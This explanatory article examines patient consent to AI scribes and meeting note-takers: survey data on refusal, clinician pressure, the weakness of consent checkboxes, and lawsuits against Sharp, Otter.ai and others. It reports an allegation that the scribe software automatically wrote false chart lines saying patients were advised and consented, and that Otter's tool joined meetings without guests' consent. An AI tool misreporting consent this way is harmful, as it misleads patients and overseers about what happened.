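Many of the New York clinicians couldn't have given the full description, because they didn't know how the vendor stored or secured the data. One physician asked and learned that the vendor would keep transcripts for up to a year and study them to improve the product. The physician said this "didn't make me comfortable".

According to The Markup, several Kaiser clinicians said that the consent process did not explain where Kaiser stores recordings, for how long, or who can hear them, partly because Kaiser had not told the clinicians. Ligia Pacheco, a psychiatric social worker, said Kaiser had refused her requests for more explanation. She recalled a supervisor telling a worried colleague that it was unprofessional to share personal beliefs about AI at work. These are the accounts of a few critics, one of them a union negotiator. But Kaiser did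 tell reporters about its 14-day storage limit, so it could presumably tell every therapist and patient too.

In the Toronto-area study, 15 of the 17 family doctors described introducing the scribe and getting consent as a burden. One recalled patients who nominally agreed and then asked many questions. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* reports that some clinics had given doctors training materials on how their chosen scribe handles data. Most of the other doctors had tried products themselves and knew varying amounts about them. The study included no patient interviews, and 12 of the doctors had used a scribe for less than six months, so some may have since become better at explaining it.

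Other clinicians don't routinely ask for consent. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,003 British general practitioners in August 2025 and found 141 who used scribes. Of these, 89 (63%) said they routinely obtained consent. One who didn't ask compared the scribe to the Dictaphone she used for referral letters. The comparison is weak, because a doctor who dictates a letter records her own voice and chooses what to include, while a scribe records whatever the patient says. Another GP relied on notices around the practice and on consulting-room desks.

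For *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) held simulated appointments in Dubai with eight psychiatrists who had never used an AI scribe. Afterwards, only two said they had asked permission to record. The patients were actors in a study, so the other six may have thought they didn't need to ask. Still, one actor said that with a real doctor she would have wanted to know where the information was going and why.

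### What patients leave unsaid

A patient can accept the scribe and then hold things back. In the New York survey, 65 of the 103 patients said a scribe would not change how they behaved at a routine physical examination. But 36 (35.0%) said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health, 42 (40.8%) about sexual health and 53 (51.5%) about illegal activity. If the therapist's 25 clients answered the same way, about nine would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health, which is what they come to her to discuss. A client who leaves out the worst part of her week has in effect refused to let the scribe hear it, but the log records only her agreement.

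Some patients had specific consequences in mind. In New York, 80 patients wanted to know whether talking about illegal activity in a recorded visit carried legal risks. One was terrified that someone could gather information about women's health and use it against her. Nicole Alvarez, a policy analyst at the Center for American Progress, told The Markup that the stigma of mental illness can affect people's jobs, custody disputes, immigration cases and security clearances. A therapist can't honestly promise that none of this will happen. The Toronto-area researchers point out that someone could request a transcript in a complaint, a malpractice case or a legal inquiry. There is less to request if the vendor deletes the transcript within days.

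How much patients hold back is less clear. In the British fracture clinic, Kathiramalai and colleagues found that 16 of 54 patients expected to be less open about their concerns, while 24 disagreed. Seven of the 17 Toronto-area doctors described patients who seemed to disclose less. These are predictions or impressions, and none of the studies compared what patients said with and without a scribe.

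The scribe might also help patients talk. The actors in Dubai noticed more eye contact when the psychiatrists weren't typing, and one psychiatrist found time to ask about past trauma. But the psychiatrists always used the scribe second, after they had already practised, and the actors had no secrets to protect. A real client may say more because her therapist is looking at her, but she may also hold back because a company is listening, and the studies can't show which effect is larger.

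### Why so few patients refuse

Clinics that use scribes report few refusals. The Kaiser rate of under 0.5% comes from an evaluation covering about 2.5 million uses. Among the British doctors who routinely asked, 79 of 89 estimated that no more than 10% of patients declined. In a palliative care pilot, *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, two residents obtained consent in all 21 cases where they went ahead with the tool. With such a tiny sample, even if one patient in ten usually refused, 21 agreements in a row would happen about one time in nine.

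People seem more reluctant about scribes when researchers ask them away from the doctor. In *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*, Shah, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,202 Stanford patients after visits with a scribe. Clinicians had to tell patients about the recording beforehand, and patients could decline it. For a future visit with the same clinician, 1,620 (73.6%) wanted the scribe again, 416 (18.9%) did not, and the rest gave no answer.

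| Who | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser patients | Refused the scribe | Under 0.5% |
| Palliative care cases | Refused the scribe | 0 of 21 |
| Stanford patients after a recorded visit | Would not want the scribe next time | 416 of 2,202 (19%) |
| New York patients given a brief description | Did not agree | 19 of 103 (18%) |
| British fracture clinic patients | Unlikely or very unlikely to opt in | 13 of 54 (24%) |
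| New York patients given a full description | Did not agree | 46 of 103 (45%) |

Surveys may exaggerate refusal, which could explain part of the gap. People can object to a scribe on a questionnaire and then not mind it with a doctor they like. The Stanford figure is harder to explain this way because those patients had just had a real visit. Patients weren't asked for their reasons, so some of the 416 may have agreed gladly and then disliked the result. Others probably went along with a scribe they would rather have avoided. The true share could be higher or lower than 19%, because nobody knows how many patients ignored the survey. About 60% of those who answered were 70 or older.

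The way clinics count refusals also lowers the rate. At Kaiser, the notice could be a sign, so a patient who never read it would count as not having refused. Some clinicians also avoid asking the people most likely to say no, which leaves those patients out of the refusal rate. New York clinicians described a "gut feeling" about which patients wouldn't like the scribe, and the Toronto-area doctor usually didn't mention it at very sensitive appointments.

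A refusal rate near zero doesn't prove that a clinic's patients are content with being recorded. The clinic could find out more by asking them anonymously, a day or two later, whether they would have preferred no recording.

### Trust, favours and pressure

Patients in New York often said they agreed because they trusted their doctor. One reasoned that if a good hospital used the tool, its board, lawyers and privacy specialists must have tested and approved it. That is sensible in a large hospital, where somebody probably has checked. But a therapist who works alone may be the only person who could have checked, and the therapist in the running example never opened her settings.

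Other patients agree as a favour. Two New York physicians reported that patients say they will accept anything that makes the doctor's life easier, and one quoted the usual reply as "Anything to help you, Doc." Consent given as a favour can be voluntary, but these patients are responding to the doctor's workload when the doctor has asked about a recording.

Kathiramalai and colleagues asked patients what they would do if their clinician recommended the scribe. Nineteen of 54 said they would be more likely to consent, 29 said it would make no difference, and six said they would be less likely to consent. The 19 might be relying on the clinician's judgement or trying not to disappoint her, but the question couldn't distinguish between these reasons.

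Patients also depend on the person asking for consent. They may need a prescription, a referral or next week's appointment, and a therapy client needs, or feels she needs, her therapist to keep liking her. One New York physician thought the power imbalance made it hard to get good consent in the moment without a long conversation, which there was no time for. A patient suggested that front-desk staff ask instead, so that nobody felt pushed into saying yes. This would reduce the pressure, but a receptionist is even less likely than a clinician to know where the recording goes.

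The clinician may be under pressure too. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, the Kaiser union negotiator, represents colleagues whom managers are investigating for late notes. She told The Markup that managers often recommend the scribe to them as a way to avoid further discipline, which she considers coercive. Kaiser says the tool gives clinicians more time for patients. If Marcucci-Morris is right, some of the therapists who ask for consent and tick the box to record it are afraid of what will happen to them if the patient refuses.

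### After a refusal

Pacheco has also been a Kaiser patient. At one appointment, her doctor told her the scribe would be used and did not ask permission. After a moment she refused. The doctor stopped the recording but seemed uncomfortable afterwards, and Pacheco later changed doctors. This is one person's account, and she was already a critic of the tool. But she knew more about the scribe than most patients do, and it still took her a moment to object.

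Refusing can be simpler when a provider asks for written consent. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) quotes an online post by someone whose provider had asked for a signature before recording therapy sessions. The writer felt uncomfortable and declined, and the quoted passage doesn't mention any argument about it.

Official guidance often promises that patients won't be worse off for refusing. A script Atiku reviewed from Health PEI, a Canadian provincial health authority, has clinicians tell patients "you can say no" and that their care won't change. Ontario's privacy commissioner requires "the same or similar level of care" for those who refuse. Saskatchewan's checklist is more practical because it asks clinics whether staff are available to take notes by hand.

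If 11 of the therapist's 25 clients refused, as the New York answers to the full description suggest they might, she would spend about two and a half to three and a quarter more hours on notes each week, losing nearly half the time the scribe saves her. Even if she is honest, this gives her a reason to keep her description short. A clinic that wants her to give the full description should allow for those hours in her schedule.

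### Stopping partway through

Two of the Toronto-area doctors found that some patients agree at the start and change their minds when the conversation changes. According to *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, one doctor promised to delete the recording, but the patient was not reassured. The doctor thought the patient didn't want anyone else to form an opinion of him or write a note about him, an objection that better data security would not have met.

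When a client asks the therapist to stop recording, she also has to decide what happens to the half hour already recorded. She may be able to delete it before the vendor receives anything if her scribe uploads audio only at the end of a session, but if it sends audio live, the vendor already has it. In the running example, she would also need to switch off retention for that session before the vendor made its permanent copy. She should know which kind of scribe she has before she tells a client that stopping is easy.

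Not everyone who wants to stop the recording will ask. The other Toronto-area doctor said that such requests usually came from patients in a very vulnerable, stressful situation. A client who has begun to cry may not want to interrupt herself to ask. Bokhari and colleagues raise the possibility of pausing the recording, or asking for consent again, when a consultation moves into a new phase. A therapist could ask, "Shall I turn this off for a while?"

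Kathiramalai and colleagues found some support for asking for consent often. Of 54 patients, 24 wanted clinicians to ask every time they used the scribe, 12 wanted to be asked at every visit, and six preferred to consent once for all future visits. The other 12 didn't want clinicians to use it at all. These patients hadn't yet experienced repeated requests, so their answers show what they expected to prefer.

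### Patients who may lack capacity

Asking again matters most when a patient's mental state changes. Bokhari and colleagues note that in acute psychosis, mania or severe depression, a patient's capacity can shift within one appointment. They cite research in which about half of patients in hospital with acute schizophrenia were impaired in at least one element of competence. Some of these patients may still be able to decide about a recording, because someone who can't weigh up two drugs may still understand that a machine is listening. Bokhari and colleagues therefore ask whether clinicians should assess capacity for the scribe separately from capacity for treatment.

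The actor who played a patient with schizophrenia thought such a patient might refuse the scribe. A clinician can respect that refusal without deciding whether the patient has the capacity to consent, since writing the notes by hand does the patient little harm. The clinician has a harder decision when a confused patient cheerfully agrees.

Hospital wards have many patients who may be unable to consent to an AI scribe. In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, Bracken, Whelehan and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten junior doctors in Ireland who had tried a scribe on simulated orthopaedic ward rounds. One said that some people on the ward probably can't consent, who would include patients with dementia or delirium. No real inpatients took part, so the study doesn't show how common the problem is. Another doctor thought it would be awkward to use the scribe if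 only some patients agreed. A team seeing 15 patients in a morning would have to switch it on and off between beds, and would be tempted to leave it running.

Leaving the scribe off for everyone who lacks capacity also has a drawback. The junior doctors expected it to produce fuller notes than they could write hours after the round, and a patient with dementia, who may not be able to repeat her history, needs good notes more than most. A relative or other proxy with legal authority could give permission when she is admitted, on the same terms offered to patients. But delirium often clears within days, so staff should ask a recovering patient directly and stop recording if she says no, whatever her proxy agreed to.

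## What a consent log proves

Suppose a client complains in November that nobody asked her before recording her session in June. The therapist is sure she asked, but she has held about 500 sessions since. The vendor has deleted the audio, so the main evidence left is one line in the consent log. That line might support any of four claims: that the therapist's account ticked the box, that the screen showed certain words, that the therapist and client discussed the recording, or that the client agreed to what the vendor then did with it.

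### Four claims and one tick

| Claim | Does the therapist's log support it? |
|---|---|
| Her account ticked the box at 10:02 | Yes, though someone else could have used her login |
| The screen showed "I confirm the client has consented" | Yes, but only the person who ticked saw it |
| She and the client talked about the recording | Only on the therapist's word |
| The client agreed to the vendor keeping a copy | No, because the wording doesn't mention a copy |

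The log can support a claim about what wording people saw only because it saves the text itself. Some systems might instead store a link to the current consent text. If the vendor of such a system rewrote the text in August, the June entry would link to wording that nobody saw in June.

The tick is weaker evidence of a consent conversation than it looks, because every recorded session has one, whether or not the therapist asked. If she asks properly before 90 of every 100 recorded sessions, an investigator who picks a recorded session at random should put the chance that she asked properly at 90%, both before and after finding the tick.

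A sentence in the therapist's own words would be more informative. Suppose she writes one after 80% of the sessions in which she asked properly, and after 10% of those in which she didn't. If she asked properly in 90 of 100 sessions, 72 would have both a proper request and a sentence, and one would have a sentence without a proper request. An investigator who finds a sentence could be about 99% sure that she asked. These rates are invented, but in general a record is evidence of a conversation only if it would be less likely to exist without one.

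### The chart that said "consented"

On 26 November 2025, patient Jose Saucedo filed a proposed class action in San Diego against Sharp HealthCare, a local health system. He alleges that a Sharp clinic recorded his July appointment without asking him, using Abridge, the scribe that Kaiser also uses. He says he found out by reading his medical notes, according to de Marco's *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*.

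Saucedo also alleges that Abridge automatically added false statements to medical charts saying that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented". He says that when he contacted the clinic, it apologised, acknowledged the recording, and told him the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month. Sharp says it can't comment on pending litigation. EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*, written after a similar suit in April 2026, described the case as still open.

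If the allegation is true, those chart entries are worse evidence of consent than the therapist's tick. She can be wrong or dishonest, but she has to assert that her client agreed. A sentence that software adds to every recorded visit involves no such assertion and shows only that the scribe was running. Saucedo says he learned of the recording from such an entry.

The allegation leaves open who was responsible. Abridge might have produced the sentence by default, or Sharp might have set it up as a template. A clinician should also have caught it. Sisson reports in *Does AI belong in the exam room?* that physicians must review and correct Abridge's drafts before they enter the medical record. But a busy doctor who checks the diagnosis and drug doses may well skip a line of boilerplate at the bottom.

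Clinicians often use ready-made sentences for honest reasons, such as to save typing after they have properly asked for consent. CTRC offers California physicians a sample chart entry stating that the patient "was informed of ambient AI documentation" and agreed aloud. *Suggested Patient Consent Script and Documentation Statement*, from the University of Calgary's Cumming School of Medicine, tells users to adapt its language to the way their scribe works, including whether the scribe stores or deletes audio. But if clinicians paste in the sentence unchanged, a reader can't tell from the chart whether they asked the patient.

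The potential damages may encourage such sentences. California's penal code allows $5,000 per violation, and Saucedo's lawyers estimate that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. At one violation each, damages for 100,000 patients would come to $500 million. That liability gives a hospital a strong reason to make sure every chart mentions consent. It can do that with one line of software, but making sure someone asks every patient takes training and time.

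Saucedo's lawyers also argue that California's medical confidentiality act requires written authorisation before a clinic shares identifiable medical information with an outside company. If they are right, a California therapist who asked every client aloud and truthfully ticked the box each time would still lack the authorisation the act requires. Sharp may have a good reply, because the act has exceptions, including one for companies that process medical data on a provider's behalf.

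### Three more suits in 2026

Three patients filed a proposed class action against two other Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, in federal court on 8 April 2026. Their lawyers, Potter Handy, allege in *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) that the systems used Abridge without "meaningful, informed consent", and that the patients received no "clear notice" that an AI tool would record them or that the audio would leave the clinic. These claims are unproven.

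The word "clear" could matter, because patients may still have received an unclear notice, such as a line in a general treatment form. If the health systems produce such a form, the court will have to decide whether it covered a recording sent to an outside company. A log that preserved the exact wording would then be useful evidence, possibly for the patients.

Patients of Pennsylvania's Allegheny Health Network have brought a class action under the state's wiretapping law, which generally requires all-party consent, as California's does. John O'Brien's *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (2026) described the suit as recently filed on 5 November. The network has 14 hospitals, and its parent company announced a deal with Abridge in August 2025, according to Abridge (2025).

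In the newest case, a parent sued Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio (Van Alstin, *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, 29 November 2026). The parent, whose two children received care there, including mental health care, claims that nobody mentioned the scribe. The parent also alleges that Abridge used recordings to improve its products, and that the hospital left out details about AI training when it asked some parents for consent. The hospital "strongly" disputes the allegations. The parent is seeking damages and a court order to stop the hospital from using the scribe.

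A good log could settle part of the Dayton dispute. The suit alleges that the hospital had adopted Abridge in all its clinics as of May 2025, but local television reported around that time that only a quarter of its providers used such tools. A list of recorded visits would show whether these two children's visits were recorded. For parents who agreed, the saved wording would show what they had agreed to. Ohio generally lets one participant record a conversation without asking the others, so the case may depend more on what happened to the recordings than on whether the parents permitted them.

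Clinics that do ask for consent may be most exposed by how they word the request. Abridge suggests that doctors tell patients they use "a tool that records our conversation to help me write my clinical note", and then ask if that is okay. A patient who says yes has agreed to a recording for a note. The script doesn't mention a company, a server or product improvement, so a perfect log of this exchange would be evidence that the patient had not been asked about any of them. Sisson could not establish whether Abridge trains later models on its customers' conversations, and the company didn't respond to a request for comment. In 2020, Abridge said it had trained its models on 10,000 hours of de-identified conversations from "fully informed and consenting patients".

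Companies that make note-takers for meetings face similar claims. Ruehr's *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits* describes those against Otter.ai.

### Ticks compared with what people did

No published study, or at least no well-known one, has observed clinicians asking for consent to a scribe and compared what they did with their logs. The nearest evidence comes from operating theatres. Before the first incision, a surgical team is supposed to pause and go through a safety checklist aloud, confirming details such as the patient's name and the procedure. Someone then ticks a box to record that the team has done this, but the safety comes from the conversation, as it does with the therapist's prompt.

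For *Implementing a Surgical Checklist*, Levy, Senter and colleagues (2012) sent observers to 142 operations on children. The hospital's records showed that the teams had completed the pre-incision checklist every time, but the observers didn't see a single team complete all of it. On average, teams carried out four of the 13 checks. They nearly always confirmed the patient's name and the procedure, so they weren't ignoring the list, but they did only the parts that seemed to matter.

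This was one hospital, and other teams do better. Pickering, Robertson and colleagues (2013) observed 294 operations in British operating theatres. Teams attempted the pre-incision check in 87% of them, but communicated all the required information in only 55% of those attempts. A yes-or-no record would not distinguish the complete checks from the incomplete ones.

Medical notes have the same weakness. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran et al., 2019) compared nine trainee emergency doctors' notes with observers' records and audio recordings of 180 patient visits. The audio confirmed only 38.5% of the notes' statements that a trainee had asked about symptoms in a particular part of the body. Observers confirmed 53.2% of the physical examinations in the notes. They may have missed some of the others, and nine trainees are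 a small group. But the doctors knew they were being watched, which should have made their notes more accurate than usual.

These gaps are too large to dismiss, but they don't give an error rate for consent logs. A therapist may be less likely to tick falsely, because she has one question to ask, not 13, and her client will notice if a recording light comes on without a word. But she ticks alone, while a surgical team has several people who could object to a false tick. The most worrying similarity is that she, like the surgical teams, may reliably do the obvious part ("Is it all right if I record?") and leave out the company, the copy and the client's right to refuse. Her log would look the same either way.

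### A patient who wanted the recording

Berdahl and colleagues could check the notes because they had audio, but patients may not be able to. In March 2026, Gail Renee Raphael had a video appointment with her doctor at The Vancouver Clinic in Washington state, and a scribe called DAX recorded it. They discussed the doctor's failed attempts to find her a rheumatologist, and at the end the doctor said she was withdrawing from Raphael's care. Raphael asked for the recording and went to court to get it.

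Washington law entitles patients to their recorded health information within 15 working days of a written request, but there are exceptions, including for information compiled and used solely for "administrative purposes". On 7 August, in *Raphael v. Mantei*, a county trial court held that this exception covered a clinic's ambient AI recording because the clinic used it to help the doctor write her note. Henry's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that the American Medical Association, which published the article, had filed a brief supporting this result. The association argued that a recording is like dictation or handwritten jottings, and that only the finished note contains the doctor's professional judgment.

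The analogy works for the doctor's medical reasoning, which the audio doesn't contain, but less well for a dispute about what somebody said. The doctor's jottings and the finished note are both her version of the conversation. Of the three, only the recording could show that her version is wrong.

The ruling has limited reach because a trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts, and this one concerned a patient's request for records. A patient who sues can ask for evidence through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant material. The association's brief argued that scribe recordings should be protected from discovery too, but the court's reported finding was about the records act. Deletion may be the greater obstacle. If the vendor deletes audio after seven, 14 or 30 days, the recording no longer exists when a patient reads her notes six weeks later.

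Even if the client in the June dispute had the audio, it might not help, because a proper recording starts after the request for consent. A recording that opened with her greeting the client at the door could show that she started it too early, but one that opened with "So, how was your week?" would be consistent with either account.

A simple fix is to keep a recording of the client's own answer. Once the scribe is running, the therapist could say, "It's recording now, and you've told me that's fine. Is that right?" The clinic would keep those ten seconds when the vendor deletes the rest. Because the clip would contain the client's voice, the clinic would need to store it as carefully as her file. Some clients may prefer a written record.

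### What a log is good for

A consent log may still discourage a therapist from recording a client without asking, because the tick is under her own name and she could lose her licence for a false statement in a client's record. This should deter a therapist who is tempted to lie more than one who ticks out of habit and believes she is telling the truth.

A log can also disprove consent more easily than prove it. Suppose the therapist's log has a tick at 9:58, and the front desk's computer shows that the client arrived at 10:04. Unless they had spoken beforehand, the therapist ticked the box before she could have asked. If all of a day's ticks come within one minute at eight in the morning, that suggests she ticked them in a batch instead of as she asked each client. An auditor could run both checks on the clinic's 23,000 recordings a year without interviewing clients or opening a transcript.

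Refusal rates can also reveal problems, but people often misread them. A 100% consent rate may mean little for a single therapist. If one client in 200 refuses, roughly the upper limit of the Kaiser figure, there is an 88% chance that none of her 25 clients will. In a clinic with 500 clients, the chance of no refusals is about 8%. If clients were as reluctant as the New York patients who heard a brief description, 18% of whom didn't agree, all 25 would agree less than 1% of the time. An auditor therefore needs some idea of the true refusal rate before drawing conclusions, and the best way to get one is to compare colleagues. If 19 therapists each have a few refusals and the twentieth never has any, someone should talk to the twentieth.

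The log in the running example doesn't allow that comparison, because it has no refusals to compare.

### A better record

Fisher Phillips' *New Class Action Targets Healthcare AI Recordings* (2025) draws practical advice from the Sharp case. The law firm, which advises employers and businesses, tells them to switch off any default text stating that a customer consented, have a person confirm consent manually, keep an audit trail, and separate the consent record from the notes. The records should be separate because an AI scribe that drafts the notes shouldn't also draft the evidence of consent to the recording.

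Manual confirmation alone would have the same gaps as the therapist's tick, so the record needs more information. An entry might look like this for a client who agreed to notes, refused to let the company keep a copy, and stopped the recording halfway through.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Wording | Version 3 of the message, with the full text saved |
| Who asked, and who answered | The therapist asked aloud; the client answered for herself |
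| Recording for notes | Yes (the other options are "no" and "not asked") |
| Company's copy | No, ticked by the client on 12 January |
| Retention setting | Off |
| Recording | 10:04 to 10:31 |
| Withdrawal | Client stopped the recording; vendor confirmed deletion at 10:40 |
| Copy of this entry | Sent to the client's portal at 11:00 |

"Not asked" may be the most useful option. A client might arrive in tears, or the therapist might forget to ask. If the form has only a checkbox, the therapist may be tempted to tick it now and ask later. With a third button, she can record in one click that she hasn't asked, and the scribe stays off.

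The client ticks the box for the company's copy, so that entry doesn't depend on the therapist's word. UC San Diego Health also combines the two kinds of evidence. It told Sisson that it gets written consent once a year, and spoken consent from the patient and everyone else in the room at each visit. The spoken request gives the patient a chance to change her mind. A clinic in Europe must be able to demonstrate consent, and would also find written and spoken consent together easier to defend than a therapist's tick.

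If the log also records the retention setting, the software can block a recording when the client has refused to let the company keep a copy but the setting is on. It could not do this with a log that contained only the word "consented".

Each withdrawal of consent needs its own log entry, with proof of the action taken in response. Fisher Phillips advises businesses to be able to halt processing at once, send the vendor a verifiable deletion request, and give the customer written confirmation. It also recommends vendor contracts that require a tamper-proof log of who opened or deleted a recording. The clinic's own log should also be tamper-proof, so that a therapist who makes a mistake adds a correction and can't rewrite the original entry.

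The log should stay short because it is sensitive too. Its existence reveals that someone is in therapy. The entry for a pause should give only the time, since a note such as "paused when discussing husband" would defeat the purpose of the pause.

### Letting the client check it

Saucedo says he discovered the recording by chance, when he read his notes. A client who received a copy of the consent entry the same day could correct it while everyone still remembered the session. The copy needs a link labeled "This isn't right". If she uses it, the clinic should ask whether she wants the audio deleted or kept until they settle the dispute, because deletion protects her privacy but destroys her best evidence. The clinic should send the copy through a secure portal, because anyone who picks up her phone could learn from a text message about the session that she is seeing a therapist.

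The clinic also has to decide where the entry belongs. Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News* points out that scribes produce transcripts, prompts and other by-products, and that health systems must decide which of these to include in the legal medical record. After the Washington ruling, a clinic there could argue that a consent log is also administrative. Putting the entry in the medical record from the start would avoid that argument and let the client request it like any other part of her chart.

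Most clients won't read the copies, so the clinic should also check a sample of sessions. It could choose them at random and send the clients two questions the next day: "Did your therapist ask before recording?" and "Did you know that a company receives the audio?" These questions would replace the observer that Levy and colleagues could put in the operating theatre, because nobody should sit in on therapy to watch a consent request. Someone other than the therapist should read the answers.

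The sample doesn't have to be large. If 100 clients answer and all of them say that the therapist asked, the clinic can be 95% confident that its therapists fail to ask in no more than about 3% of sessions. With 300 such answers, the limit falls to about 1%. These limits are approximate, because some clients will misremember and unhappy clients may be more or less likely to reply. If ten of the 100 say that nobody asked, the clinic should compare their answers with the log entries for the same sessions. If all ten entries read "yes", the clinic would have reason to doubt the other 22,990 entries too.

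## Does one person's confirmation protect someone else?

Suppose a woman tells a tree surgeon that her neighbour has agreed to let him fell an oak in the neighbour's garden, and signs a form to confirm it. If the neighbour did agree, her agreement makes the felling permissible and the form is only a report of it. If she didn't, the form doesn't remove her right to keep the tree. She has still lost her oak, though the tree surgeon may be less to blame because he relied on the form.

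On Manson and O'Neill's account, a person who consents waives an obligation that others owe her, so nobody else can normally waive it. A client can give up her right to have only her therapist hear the session, but her therapist can't give it up for her by ticking "I confirm the client has consented", however honest the therapist is.

One person can consent for another only if she already has the authority to do so. A parent can usually agree for a young child, and a proxy can agree for a patient who lacks capacity. A client could also tell her therapist, "Record whenever you think it's useful." That would give the therapist real authority, though she would have a conflict of interest, because recording saves her 15 minutes of typing. Most clients give no such instruction, so the therapist asks the client and ticks the box to report the answer.

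### What an attestation can do

An attestation can still protect the client indirectly. It reminds the therapist to ask the client, and if she ticks the box without asking, it shows who made the false statement. How much this helps depends on the therapist's position.

In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop where 30 experts discussed, among other things, who should answer for what AI agents do. They argue that a human supervisor needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and procedures to follow when something goes wrong. They also say that audit trails are not enough without real responsibilities behind them.

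The same conditions apply to the therapist's checkbox. She has the power to leave the scribe off. She has enough information only if she knows where the recording goes, and she has authority only if her clinic accepts that a refusal will take up more of her time. She also needs a complaints procedure, so that if a client says nobody asked for consent, someone investigates and has the recording deleted. If these conditions are met, the tick is a useful safeguard.

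A therapist's tick confirming a client's consent may only shift liability. Suppose the vendor's contract makes the clinic responsible for consent, and the clinic makes each therapist tick a box. If a client complains that the vendor kept her transcript, the vendor can blame the clinic, and the clinic can blame the therapist, who never knew about the copy. The client has someone to accuse, but the vendor still has her transcript and little reason to stop keeping transcripts by default.

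Some of that shift is fair. Only the therapist can ask the client face to face, so she should answer for failing to ask. The vendor chose the retention default and knows what it does with transcripts, so it should answer for those. A good way to judge an attestation is by what happens when it turns out to be false. The client gets some protection if the vendor stops using the recording and deletes every copy, though the vendor in the running example can't do that. If the clinic only disciplines the therapist, the client gets very little protection.

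### Four people who never touch the box

When a therapist ticks the consent box for a client, the client is an affected third party. Having the client tick it herself solves this, at least for her own words. A solution is harder to find for other people whose details the recording may contain.

| Person | Who clicks | Can someone ask first? | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client or patient | The therapist or doctor | Yes | Refuse, stop the recording, complain to the clinic or licensing board, or sue |
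| A companion in the room | The therapist or doctor, often only about the patient | Yes, with one more question | Refuse, leave, or sue where everyone must consent |
| Someone discussed but absent | The therapist or the client | Rarely, without exposing the client | Very few, since he probably never finds out |
| A meeting guest | The host or another user of the tool | Yes, if the host or the tool discloses the recording | Object, leave, remove a visible bot, or sue in some cases |

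Kaiser told Sisson that its care teams should ask patients and anyone accompanying them before using the scribe, and UC San Diego Health has a similar rule. If a client brings her husband to a session, the therapist can ask them both in a few seconds. The log should have a separate entry for him, because "the client has consented" doesn't show whether anyone asked him.

The client might agree to the scribe when her companion doesn't. A sister who came for moral support could wait outside, but if the companion is essential to the session, as an interpreter or a carer may be, the therapist should leave the scribe off. This gives one person a veto over a tool that another wants, but it only means that the therapist has to write the notes herself.

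### One-party and all-party consent

American recording laws differ on how many people must agree. Under the federal Wiretap Act, one party's consent is generally enough. The therapist is a party, so her own consent can make the recording lawful under that act, even if she never asks her client or ticks a box confirming that the client agreed.

Section 632 of California's penal code is stricter and requires the consent of all parties. If the client and her husband are both in the room and only she agrees, the recording may be unlawful. A therapist who sees clients by video in several states would be wise to follow the strictest rule that might apply.

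A one-party rule doesn't release the therapist from her other duties. She still owes her client confidentiality, and in Illinois she needs the client's written consent before recording.

Someone who agrees to be recorded may not have agreed to everything else done with the conversation. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a Californian suit by a woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant and reached a voice agent made by SoundHound AI. She heard that the call "will be recorded", but argues in her complaint that this gave her no notice that an AI company would receive the conversation and use it for its own purposes. A therapist who asks only for permission to record leaves out the same information.

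### Otter.ai and the guests

Otter.ai's Notetaker joins video meetings as a visible participant and transcribes them. Justin Brewer, who had no Otter account, attended a Zoom meeting in February 2025 where someone else was using it. In *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), his proposed class action, he alleges that Notetaker asked only the host for permission, and only if the host had no Otter account. If the host had an account and had linked it to the meeting software, Notetaker could join without anyone's express agreement. Otter could email guests a warning beforehand, but that setting was off by default.

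The person whose account brought the tool into a meeting may not be there. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026), once a user gives Otter access to a calendar, the tool automatically joins the user's meetings, including ones the user has declined.

Otter's terms left it to customers to obtain other people's consent. The privacy policy that Brewer quotes asked account holders to "please make sure" they had the necessary permissions from "co-workers, friends or other third parties". Otter didn't have to check whether they had asked. This request is even weaker than the therapist's attestation, because she has to state each time that her client agreed.

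Otter also disclosed in its policy that it trained its AI on de-identified recordings, and on transcripts that might contain personal information. It obtained "explicit permission" before its staff or contractors reviewed a particular recording by hand, and a user could give that permission by ticking a box when rating a transcript's quality. One user could therefore let strangers review a conversation among ten people, even though the other nine had never seen the box.

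According to the complaint, a rival, Read.ai, lets any participant stop a recording, including people who don't use its service. That suggests vendors could give every guest a veto.

### Why the vendor's own use matters

Brewer's suit became part of a consolidated case, which Otter asked the court to dismiss. The company argued that it only provided a service at the direction of the account holder or host, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). On that view, the host is part of the conversation and uses Otter like a tape recorder, so Otter is no more an eavesdropper than the recorder's manufacturer would be.

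The plaintiffs replied that Otter keeps the conversations and uses them to develop its products, so it is more like a stranger listening on the line. In August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee found this plausible enough for the case to continue. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that she let the main claims under federal and California wiretapping law proceed, as well as claims under an Illinois law on biometric data such as voiceprints. She dismissed the computer-hacking claims but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them.

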